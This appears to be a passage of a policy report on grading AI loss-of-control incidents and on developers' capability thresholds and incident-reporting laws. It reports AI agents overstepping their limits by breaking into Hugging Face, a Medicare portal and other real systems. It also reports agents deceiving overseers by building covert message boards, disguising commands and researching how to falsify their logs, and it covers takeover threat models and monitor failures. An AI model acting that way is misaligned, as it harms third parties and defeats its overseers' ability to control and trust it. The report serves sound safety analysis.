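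Ratings are also open to pressure. National officials rate events in their own countries, and the IAEA encourages them to share events at Level 2 or above but cannot require it. Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown* describes an event at an American fuel plant that came close to an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. The plant closed for seven months, but secrecy rules meant to thwart terrorists initially kept the event from the public. Gregory Jaczko, an American nuclear regulator, later said the regulators should have reported it at the start.

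AI companies would have more reason to give their own incidents low ratings if customers and investors used the ratings to compare companies. The IAEA advises against using INES to compare organisations, partly because serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics. An outside body could assign the ratings instead, but it would need the company's logs to establish which safety layers had worked. It could also follow the IAEA's practice of publishing a provisional rating quickly and explaining any later change.

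## How severe were the AI agent escapes of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Few incidents have left such detailed records, so this one is a good case for testing the severity scales.

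### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

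*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Their main aim was therefore to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems, rather than to steal answers.

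According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and copied part of it to public pages. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI took longer, despite earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run in which agents were already using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed it. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

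On 19 July, different agents set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to the attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate test had found keys left behind by the first group and used them to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

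### What other searches found

After the disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and reported on 30 July that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software store, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real.

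Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures. The models had been told in the tests that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later gave a harsher assessment, concluding that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

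The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded similar incidents with models from both companies. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and points out that the agents had not escaped, since it had deliberately given them internet access.

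The intrusion into an Australian government server came before all of these disclosures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read and wrote files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying much the same.

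OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

More cases emerged that autumn. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says Meta also admitted to an incident, and Willison (2026) notes that the Wikimedia Foundation found traces of OpenAI agents on its projects.

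### Grading the Hugging Face incident

The table shows grades for the Hugging Face incident on the scales from earlier sections. Only the grade from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has been published. The others come from applying each scale's rules to the known facts.

| Scale | What it grades | Grade | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | Economic damage | Deviation, the mildest | No |
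| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Harm in 13 categories | Probably Minor | No |
| IST warning levels | Evidence of dangerous behaviour, and its spread | Level 2 of 5, jointly with other incidents | Yes |
| METR's robustness tiers | Effort needed to find and stop the agents | Survived casual notice, but not a full investigation | No |
| Nuclear-style layer count | Safeguards lost | Level 3, the highest for an event of this kind | No |
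| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Need for an international response | Escalate, if OpenAI had lost control | No |

The incident ranks low on the damage scales. It falls in Deviation, the lowest of Stix and colleagues' degrees, unless it cost more than $1.4 billion, which is very unlikely. On their scale, a loss of $10 million would score 47 and a loss of $100 million 54, well below the boundary at 62. The incident fits their verbal description of a Deviation less well, because a Deviation should be easy to contain and these agents had a new message board three days after OpenAI took the old one down.

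The layer count gives a much higher grade. Permissions failed because agents obtained administrator credentials that nobody had granted them, and isolation failed because they reached the internet. Monitoring and shutdown, which count as one layer, also failed, because OpenAI found the attack through an alert that came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. With no layers left, the event is Level 3 if such a capable model could have caused an accident at Level 5 or above, and Level 2 if the worst case was milder. Counting Hugging Face's own defences as a remaining layer would not change either result.

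IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents together as Level 2, because the behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems and all the cases involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. But IST's scheme allows Level 3 when a single system shows two or more warning signs, and IST identifies two in the Hugging Face case and three in AISI's. Level 3 therefore seems to fit at least as well.

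IST also published its grade on 6 August, almost three weeks before the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack. Those reports showed that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had successfully disguised. An analyst who read those reports could reasonably choose Level 4, which covers systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms.

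The incident would probably not count as a loss of control under the 2026 Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of noticing and at a bearable cost.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the most alarming published judgement, from Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators. Cotra felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which agents first take over the AI company.

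Cotra was comparing the incident with typical cheating by AI agents six months earlier, not giving a 50% probability of a takeover. Back then, a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. The OpenAI incident involved far more agents, which cooperated much more, were much more deceptive and had much more ambitious unauthorised goals. Cotra argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside the company, and that they will probably be able to keep one running within about six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security until they controlled how it built its next systems.

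Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was also worried about the agents' cooperation. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) says the scariest features of the attack were the agents' communication and selflessness. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Clark thinks humans have historically been very bad at this sort of coordination, and that AI systems may be both better at it and much faster.

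Others thought even the word "rogue" went too far. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science in July that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". On this view, people had designed a test that rewarded success, relaxed the security controls, and underestimated what the models would do to succeed. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts most of these facts but calls the conclusion deeply misleading. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that causes a catastrophe by relentlessly pursuing the harmless goal it was given. If that system does not count as rogue either, it is no reassurance to hear that the agents did not go rogue.

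Haggstrom's reply is convincing on severity. A stolen password is as useful to an agent with its own agenda as to one that is only trying to raise its test score. Buckley's description predates the evidence that some agents had stopped working on their assigned tasks. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some began gathering access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Still, Buckley was right that the agents' projects grew out of the test. IST also concluded that in every incident it studied, the agents were trying to complete their tasks or appear to have completed them, and had no broader goal.

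These judgements could all be true. The incident did little damage, defeated nearly every safeguard OpenAI had in place, and may have brought the world much closer to a catastrophe. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude deleted a real company's records and put malicious code on 15 real systems, which may well be worse damage than anything the agents did at Hugging Face. But these incidents would presumably be much less advanced on Cotra's measure, because each run involved one agent working alone and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

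The weak point in Cotra's estimate is the idea of a halfway mark. We can't place one without knowing what steps an AI takeover would require, and nobody knows that. The remaining steps may also be harder than the ones already taken. The agents at OpenAI were trying to fool an automated scorer and had not succeeded by 13 July. To keep control of a company, they would have to fool people who were actively looking for them, and perhaps keep doing so for months.

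Cotra's best answer is that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people, so their failure to hide is little evidence of what they could have done. A future group of agents that tried harder to hide might leave much less evidence. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she worries that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". OpenAI also called the incident a warning shot, so the company and its sternest critics agree that the damage was a poor measure of the incident's importance.

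### Counting small incidents

Most cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions are far less dramatic. IST describes an OpenAI model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its test environment so that it could also publish them on a public website. No severity scale would rate this highly, but tracking many such cases could show whether the behaviour is spreading.

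The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of incidents like these and counted over 300 for July 2026. That count is a useful minimum, but changes in it are hard to interpret, because it includes an incident only if someone notices it and reports it where the Observatory can find it. If 1 in 100 incidents is counted, 300 reports represent 30,000 incidents. If publicity about Hugging Face then made people twice as likely to report what they saw, the count would double to 600 without any change in how agents behaved. The count could also rise because more people used agents, even if each agent misbehaved less often.

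Reports are a biased sample of severity too. Among the incidents people notice, serious cases are probably over-represented, because a deleted database makes a better story than a quietly skipped test. Incidents that agents conceal are missing from the reports. A severity score based on a user's account also covers only what the user saw. The user may know that the agent deleted a folder, but not that it had found a password to all the company's files.

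Dating the larger incidents of 2026 by when the public first heard of them distorts the trend. The incidents appear as a sudden wave between July and October, although they started happening much earlier.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | After the 30 July report |
| First of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | 30 July |
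| OpenAI agents first reach the internet through the package store | May | August |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | July |

The announcements came close together partly because companies searched old records after the Hugging Face attack. Agents may also have become more dangerous during the year, but the dates of the announcements are poor evidence of that.

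Searching a fixed set of records gives a more reliable trend. After missing the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If the company repeated the search every quarter with the same method, a rise in incidents would probably mean that the models or the company's testing had changed. But this works only for a company's own records, and it relies on an AI model to recognise misbehaviour by similar models. Public reports are still needed for incidents on customers' machines.

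### What a near-miss grade needs

Several of these incidents could easily have ended worse. To grade them as near misses, an investigator has to establish what worse outcome was possible, what prevented it, and whether the same thing would prevent it again.

| Incident | What could have happened | What prevented it | Would it work again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | A deeper or longer intrusion | Most agents stopped at once, then Hugging Face locked out the rest | The first cause is unknown; the second depends on the victim |
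| Agents replace a trusted file in OpenAI's package store | Other test machines run the agents' code | No machine happened to load the file | No reason to think so |
| Anthropic's research model breaks into outside accounts | Further attacks on real systems | The model realised the accounts were real | Usually not |
| Agent offers malicious code to an open-source project | The project's users install it | A human maintainer refused it | Only if the reviewer is careful |
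| Agent enters the Medicare portal | Unclear | Nobody is known to have intervened | Unclear |

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped simultaneously, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers do not know why the agents stopped, but the attack might have lasted longer if they had not. Hugging Face's defences then worked, but IST points out that it was an unusual target, an AI company that uses AI to detect intruders. A hospital or a small charity might not have noticed the attack.

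The hardest part to establish is what could have happened, because people can imagine almost anything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, thinks the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, or even having copied their own weights elsewhere, though he doubts that they did. The METR and Redwood investigation cannot determine whether either happened, because its agreed scope ended on 13 July and excluded both the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. An investigator with wider access could check whether the agents' credentials would have let them reach the weights. If so, copying the weights was a real possibility, and the grade should reflect it. If the weights were behind a further barrier that the agents never tested, the agents came less close to copying them.

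A sensible limit is to consider only outcomes that were one more failure away. On the nuclear scale, the highest near-miss rating applies only to such events. OpenAI says that a test machine could have loaded and run the replaced file automatically on starting up, so that outcome counts, although the company found no evidence that any machine did this. A complete takeover of OpenAI would have required many more steps, so it falls outside the limit.

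Investigators can measure how much the outcome of an incident depended on luck by replaying it. An AI model, unlike a person, can be returned to the same situation many times with no memory of what followed. Anthropic restarted its models from various points in the recorded incidents. One of them, the internal research model, had originally stopped its attack when it realised that its targets were real, but it went on attacking in most of the replays. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome, which would otherwise have looked like a success for the model's training, may have been lucky.

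Replays can also show whether a proposed remedy would have helped. Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model. It still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An ambiguous warning would therefore probably not have stopped it from uploading the malicious package. Anthropic also tested its newer monitoring systems on the transcripts of its incidents. The systems that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

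The results could be used to count safety layers. If a safeguard must work at least 99 times in 100 to count as a layer, a model's own restraint does not qualify in these situations. In Anthropic's recreation of one type of test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The vigilance of the open-source maintainer who rejected the malicious code would be harder to score, because nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

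A model that recognises a replay as a test may behave better or worse than it did the first time, so Anthropic is cautious about its replay results. Replays also require access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access was a reasonable precaution, but while the restriction lasts, nobody can find out how often the same agents would have gone further given the same chance.

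When an incident cannot be replayed, a near-miss grade should not treat luck as a safeguard. The unexplained halt on 12 July would therefore not count as one, nor would the fact that no machine loaded the replaced file. For the Medicare portal, investigators would first have to find out whether the agent could have reached patient records from where it was. If it could have but had no use for them, no safeguard protected those records on 19 June.

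## Why do company frameworks set capability thresholds instead?

Investigators can grade a near miss only after something has gone wrong, but an AI developer has to decide whether to keep training or release a model before it has done anything. Many developers use a frontier safety framework to decide. This is a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies. Their thresholds are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards, so a model can reach one without having harmed anybody.

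### Harms and abilities in four frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could cause them. OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August but was still applying the existing thresholds two weeks later.

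For each framework, the table compares one category about weapons or cyberattacks with one about AI systems that act or improve on their own. The Google DeepMind entries follow the wording of version 3.0, from September 2025.

| Framework | Weapons or cyberattacks | Autonomy, misalignment or self-improvement | Which names a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" | The model can fully automate AI research, or speed it up fivefold for several months | Neither |
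| Google DeepMind | The model helps with cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model's awareness and stealth are such that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control | The first |
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress | The first |
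| Meta | A cheaper or easier cyberattack causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | "Loss of ability to monitor AI behavior during operation" | The first |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the company's cyber threshold, which, like its self-improvement threshold, is defined by an ability. An insurer could make a fair attempt at pricing an attack on well-protected systems, because similar attacks have happened. But nobody has comparable records for fully automated AI research, which might produce new medicines, a rogue deployment or both.

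Anthropic's research threshold is a rate of progress rather than strictly an ability of a model, since it also depends on how many researchers the company employs and how much computing power they have. Meta's second category is the failure of a safeguard. A hazard can take any of these forms, and none of them naturally comes with a number of victims.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI does have a general harm endpoint, severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A loss of $200 billion would score 77 on Stix and colleagues' scale and is more than 100 times the upper limit for a Deviation. The harm from the attack on Hugging Face was far below OpenAI's threshold.

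The company uses this definition to choose which abilities to track, not to grade events. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests an ability must pass. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning people could not already cause it on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning people feel it at once or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

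The last test depends on the harm, not on whether anyone lost control of the AI. An engineered pandemic would pass even if the AI system that helped design the virus had obeyed its user throughout. The idle system on its rented servers would pass only if its escape were certain to lead to severe harm. It would not pass just because nobody could switch it off, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only casualties and economic damage.

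Most of the abilities closest to loss of control have not passed all five tests. OpenAI puts long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in its Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models and evaluations. These abilities seem to fall short because the paths to harm are vague and the abilities are hard to measure, not because the harm would be too small.

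Self-improvement did pass, and OpenAI says its concern is that it could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can do the research by itself, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. An evaluator could apply both thresholds without deciding how much harm a loss of control would do.

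Meta uses nearly the same tests, but has no separate one for measurability. It accepts that some catastrophic harms will fail these tests because they are gradual or partly repairable, and it leaves those harms to its other safety processes. The tests therefore exclude much of passive loss of control. Meta describes people losing their skills and ceding oversight to AI, but lists this among the threats that need more research before it can set a threshold.

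### DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would help achieve a goal, including steps nobody asked for. For example, an agent whose goal is to pass a test might reason that it should first find out who is watching. Google DeepMind set two levels for this ability in version 3.0 of its framework.

A model reaches the first level when it knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. The main further safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A model reaches the second level when DeepMind cannot rule out the same result even with that monitor in place, perhaps because the model can plan without writing its plans down. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises such policies,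 DeepMind does not expect automated monitoring to still be enough if models reach the stronger levels.

The phrase "cannot rule out" gives companies an incentive to test their models well. A company that counts undetected escapes can improve its record by not looking for them. Under DeepMind's wording, a company with poor tests has little evidence for ruling anything out, so it should sooner treat its models as having reached the level. The weakness is that someone inside the company decides how much evidence is enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, says the current version still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

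Version 3.1 merged the misalignment category with the one for AI research. This makes sense because a model that does much of a developer's research would have unusually good opportunities to weaken the developer's control. The phrase "undermining human control" also comes close to naming loss of control as the outcome to avoid. But the levels grade how hard a model would be to oversee, so they resemble METR's robustness tiers more than a measure of harm.

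### Meta's failed safeguards

Meta organises its framework by outcomes, but the framework doesn't say what loss of control would do to people. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. It also tracks two narrower outcomes. One is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, for instance because new capabilities emerge faster than staff can test for them. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, because the model disables its monitors or learns to behave well only when the monitors would detect misbehaviour.

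Meta stops there because it thinks many of the eventual harms, and their timing, cannot reasonably be foreseen, whereas many paths to those harms run through the same few safeguards. It therefore assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if an AI system ceased to perform as intended.

This puts Meta closer to those who count loss of control as a hazard than its list of outcomes suggests, because the safeguards matter for what would follow if they failed. The assumption also avoids the forecasting problem only by treating the catastrophe as certain, without specifying its size or date. That may be prudent for a company deciding whether to release a model, but an analyst could not use the assumption to grade an incident. Under it, a monitor failure would lead to the same unspecified catastrophe whether it lasted an afternoon or was permanent. The afternoon-long failure would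 not meet Meta's definition of loss of control, because staff could regain the ability to monitor the model.

Capability thresholds are practical because Meta can test for the abilities involved. It starts with fairly simple checks, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours, or carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task much worse. If a model passes any of these checks, Meta runs harder tests, including whether the model can identify a monitoring system and get past it undetected. METR has found agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, so the two-hour check probably no longer distinguishes between leading models.

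Meta tests what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. Its illustrative criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Meta does not derive these numbers from any amount of harm. A model that misbehaved in half of its test scenarios could cause a disaster or a series of nuisances, depending on what its operators let it do.

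### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest example of a warning that can be triggered while the risk of harm is still low. Its August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July and found the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be low. METR had access to a private version of the report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

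Both judgements can be right. The threshold concerns how fast AI research is going, while the risk of catastrophe depends on what the resulting models can do, what they tend to do, and which safeguards hold. The threshold is useful as a warning only if Anthropic can cross it without causing a disaster, but crossing it doesn't show how much harm a disaster would do.

It is also difficult to decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed. METR studied Anthropic again in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

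Suppose AI caused 60% of the acceleration. If progress doubled overall, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one, short of the doubling that the threshold requires. If progress tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.2 times, which crosses the threshold. The result also depends on whether the threshold counts only AI's contribution, and on the starting point. Researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the increase would be larger if measured against the pace without any AI help. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

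Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

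*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the company is uncertain. A securities filing the next day says that the company has determined it has met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. No severity scale for incidents could have recorded that Anthropic had met the threshold, because that determination was based partly on models that did not yet exist.

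### The case for testing abilities

The strongest reason for capability thresholds is that a developer can act on them before harm occurs. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level and required stronger safeguards. With severe harm as the trigger, OpenAI would have had to wait for thousands of casualties or rely on a forecast of them.

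Capability thresholds also let people agree on a precaution without agreeing on an endpoint. A republican and someone who counts only deaths would disagree about whether a benevolent AI system that nobody can remove has harmed anyone. They could still agree that a developer should improve its monitoring before using a model that can get past the current monitors. Similarly, inspectors can enforce a fire code's limit on how much petrol a shop may store without deciding whether a burnt warehouse is worse than a burnt house.

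The first reason is weaker than it was, because tests are not keeping up with the models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to distinguish them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Developers then have to rely more on estimates of how much AI is speeding up their work, or on forecasts like the one in Anthropic's filing, which are less simple than test results but still easier to produce than a forecast of deaths.

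### What the thresholds cannot grade

A capability threshold shows only which side of a line a model falls on, so it can't grade the severity of harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about seven weeks before OpenAI placed any model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and its thresholds don't grade that attack. Astra later reached the Critical level because of what it could do with the right tools and access. An analyst who treated that level as a severity score would rate the assessment of Astra as more severe than a real intrusion.

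The labels cannot be used to compare harm across categories either. OpenAI uses the word Critical both for models that can attack many hardened systems and for models that can improve themselves without human researchers. It has not put these dangers on a common scale of deaths or money, so the shared label does not establish that they are equally bad. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) partly fill this gap for misalignment by assessing how likely a model's actions are to contribute substantially to "later catastrophic outcomes". This approach brings back consequences, which have to be forecast.

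Companies also make more specific promises at thresholds where the harm is more definite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, reports that Anthropic committed to specific protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what its competitors did. These include access controls and classifiers that block dangerous answers. Anthropic's promises were vaguer at the two thresholds without a countable harm. For high-stakes sabotage, it promised to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. For automated research, it promised to pursue the relevant goals in its own published roadmap. These promises may be vaguer simply because Anthropic knows less about which safeguards would work against misaligned models.

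Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but dropped that rule when it rewrote its framework in 2025. Meta's 2025 framework required the company to stop development at the critical threshold, while the 2026 version lets development continue if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The 2026 revision also made Meta's thresholds easier to reach. A model used to count as high or critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it generally has to "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore count as high or critical risk, but with milder consequences for the company.

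Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons between its February and August risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify any threshold they cross without visible harm. Anthropic's November filing is some evidence against this, since the company declared it had met the research threshold shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. Some revisions are also improvements, because a definition written for 2023 models may make little sense for 2026 models.

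A company could also change a definition of harm, but outsiders would find that change easier to judge. If OpenAI raised its definition of severe harm from thousands of deaths to tens of thousands, any member of the public could see that it was tolerating more harm. Few could tell whether raising a capability threshold from a fivefold acceleration of research to a tenfold one had made the world less safe, and the people best able to explain it mostly work for the companies.

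## What do laws count as a reportable loss of control?

California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. Each law has to specify which events are serious enough to report, and a company cannot change those criteria as it can its own thresholds.

### California's four kinds of incident

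California's SB 53 starts from the idea of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
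- act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A loss of $1 billion would score 61 on Stix and colleagues' scale, just below the upper limit for a Deviation.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the law recognises four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | Must it cause harm? |
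|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes, presumably to more than 50 people or above $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

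The law does not define loss of control, so a developer whose model has injured somebody must still decide which of the competing definitions applies. The injury requirement also has the odd result that a loss of control is reportable if it breaks one person's arm, but probably not if it does $900 million of damage and injures nobody, unless the model also deceived its developer.

Legislators amended the bill to narrow some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Only the deception clause still covers harmless events, and it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The clause also brings back the forecasting problem, because someone must judge whether the deception made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. It would not cover an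 agent that escaped through a badly configured network without hiding anything.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so if an escaped model were threatening a hospital but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have to give an urgent warning only if the model had deceived the developer.

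Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A harmless escape might appear in one of these summaries, but the law does not require developers to list individual events.

### Faster reports in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also requires a report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires one only once an incident has definitely occurred. For example, a developer that reasonably believed its escaped model had tampered with a hospital's records and caused a patient's death would have to report this in New York without waiting for proof.

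Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that both states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. Their officials will therefore hear about the same narrow set of events sooner than California's will. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three state laws on incident reporting, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

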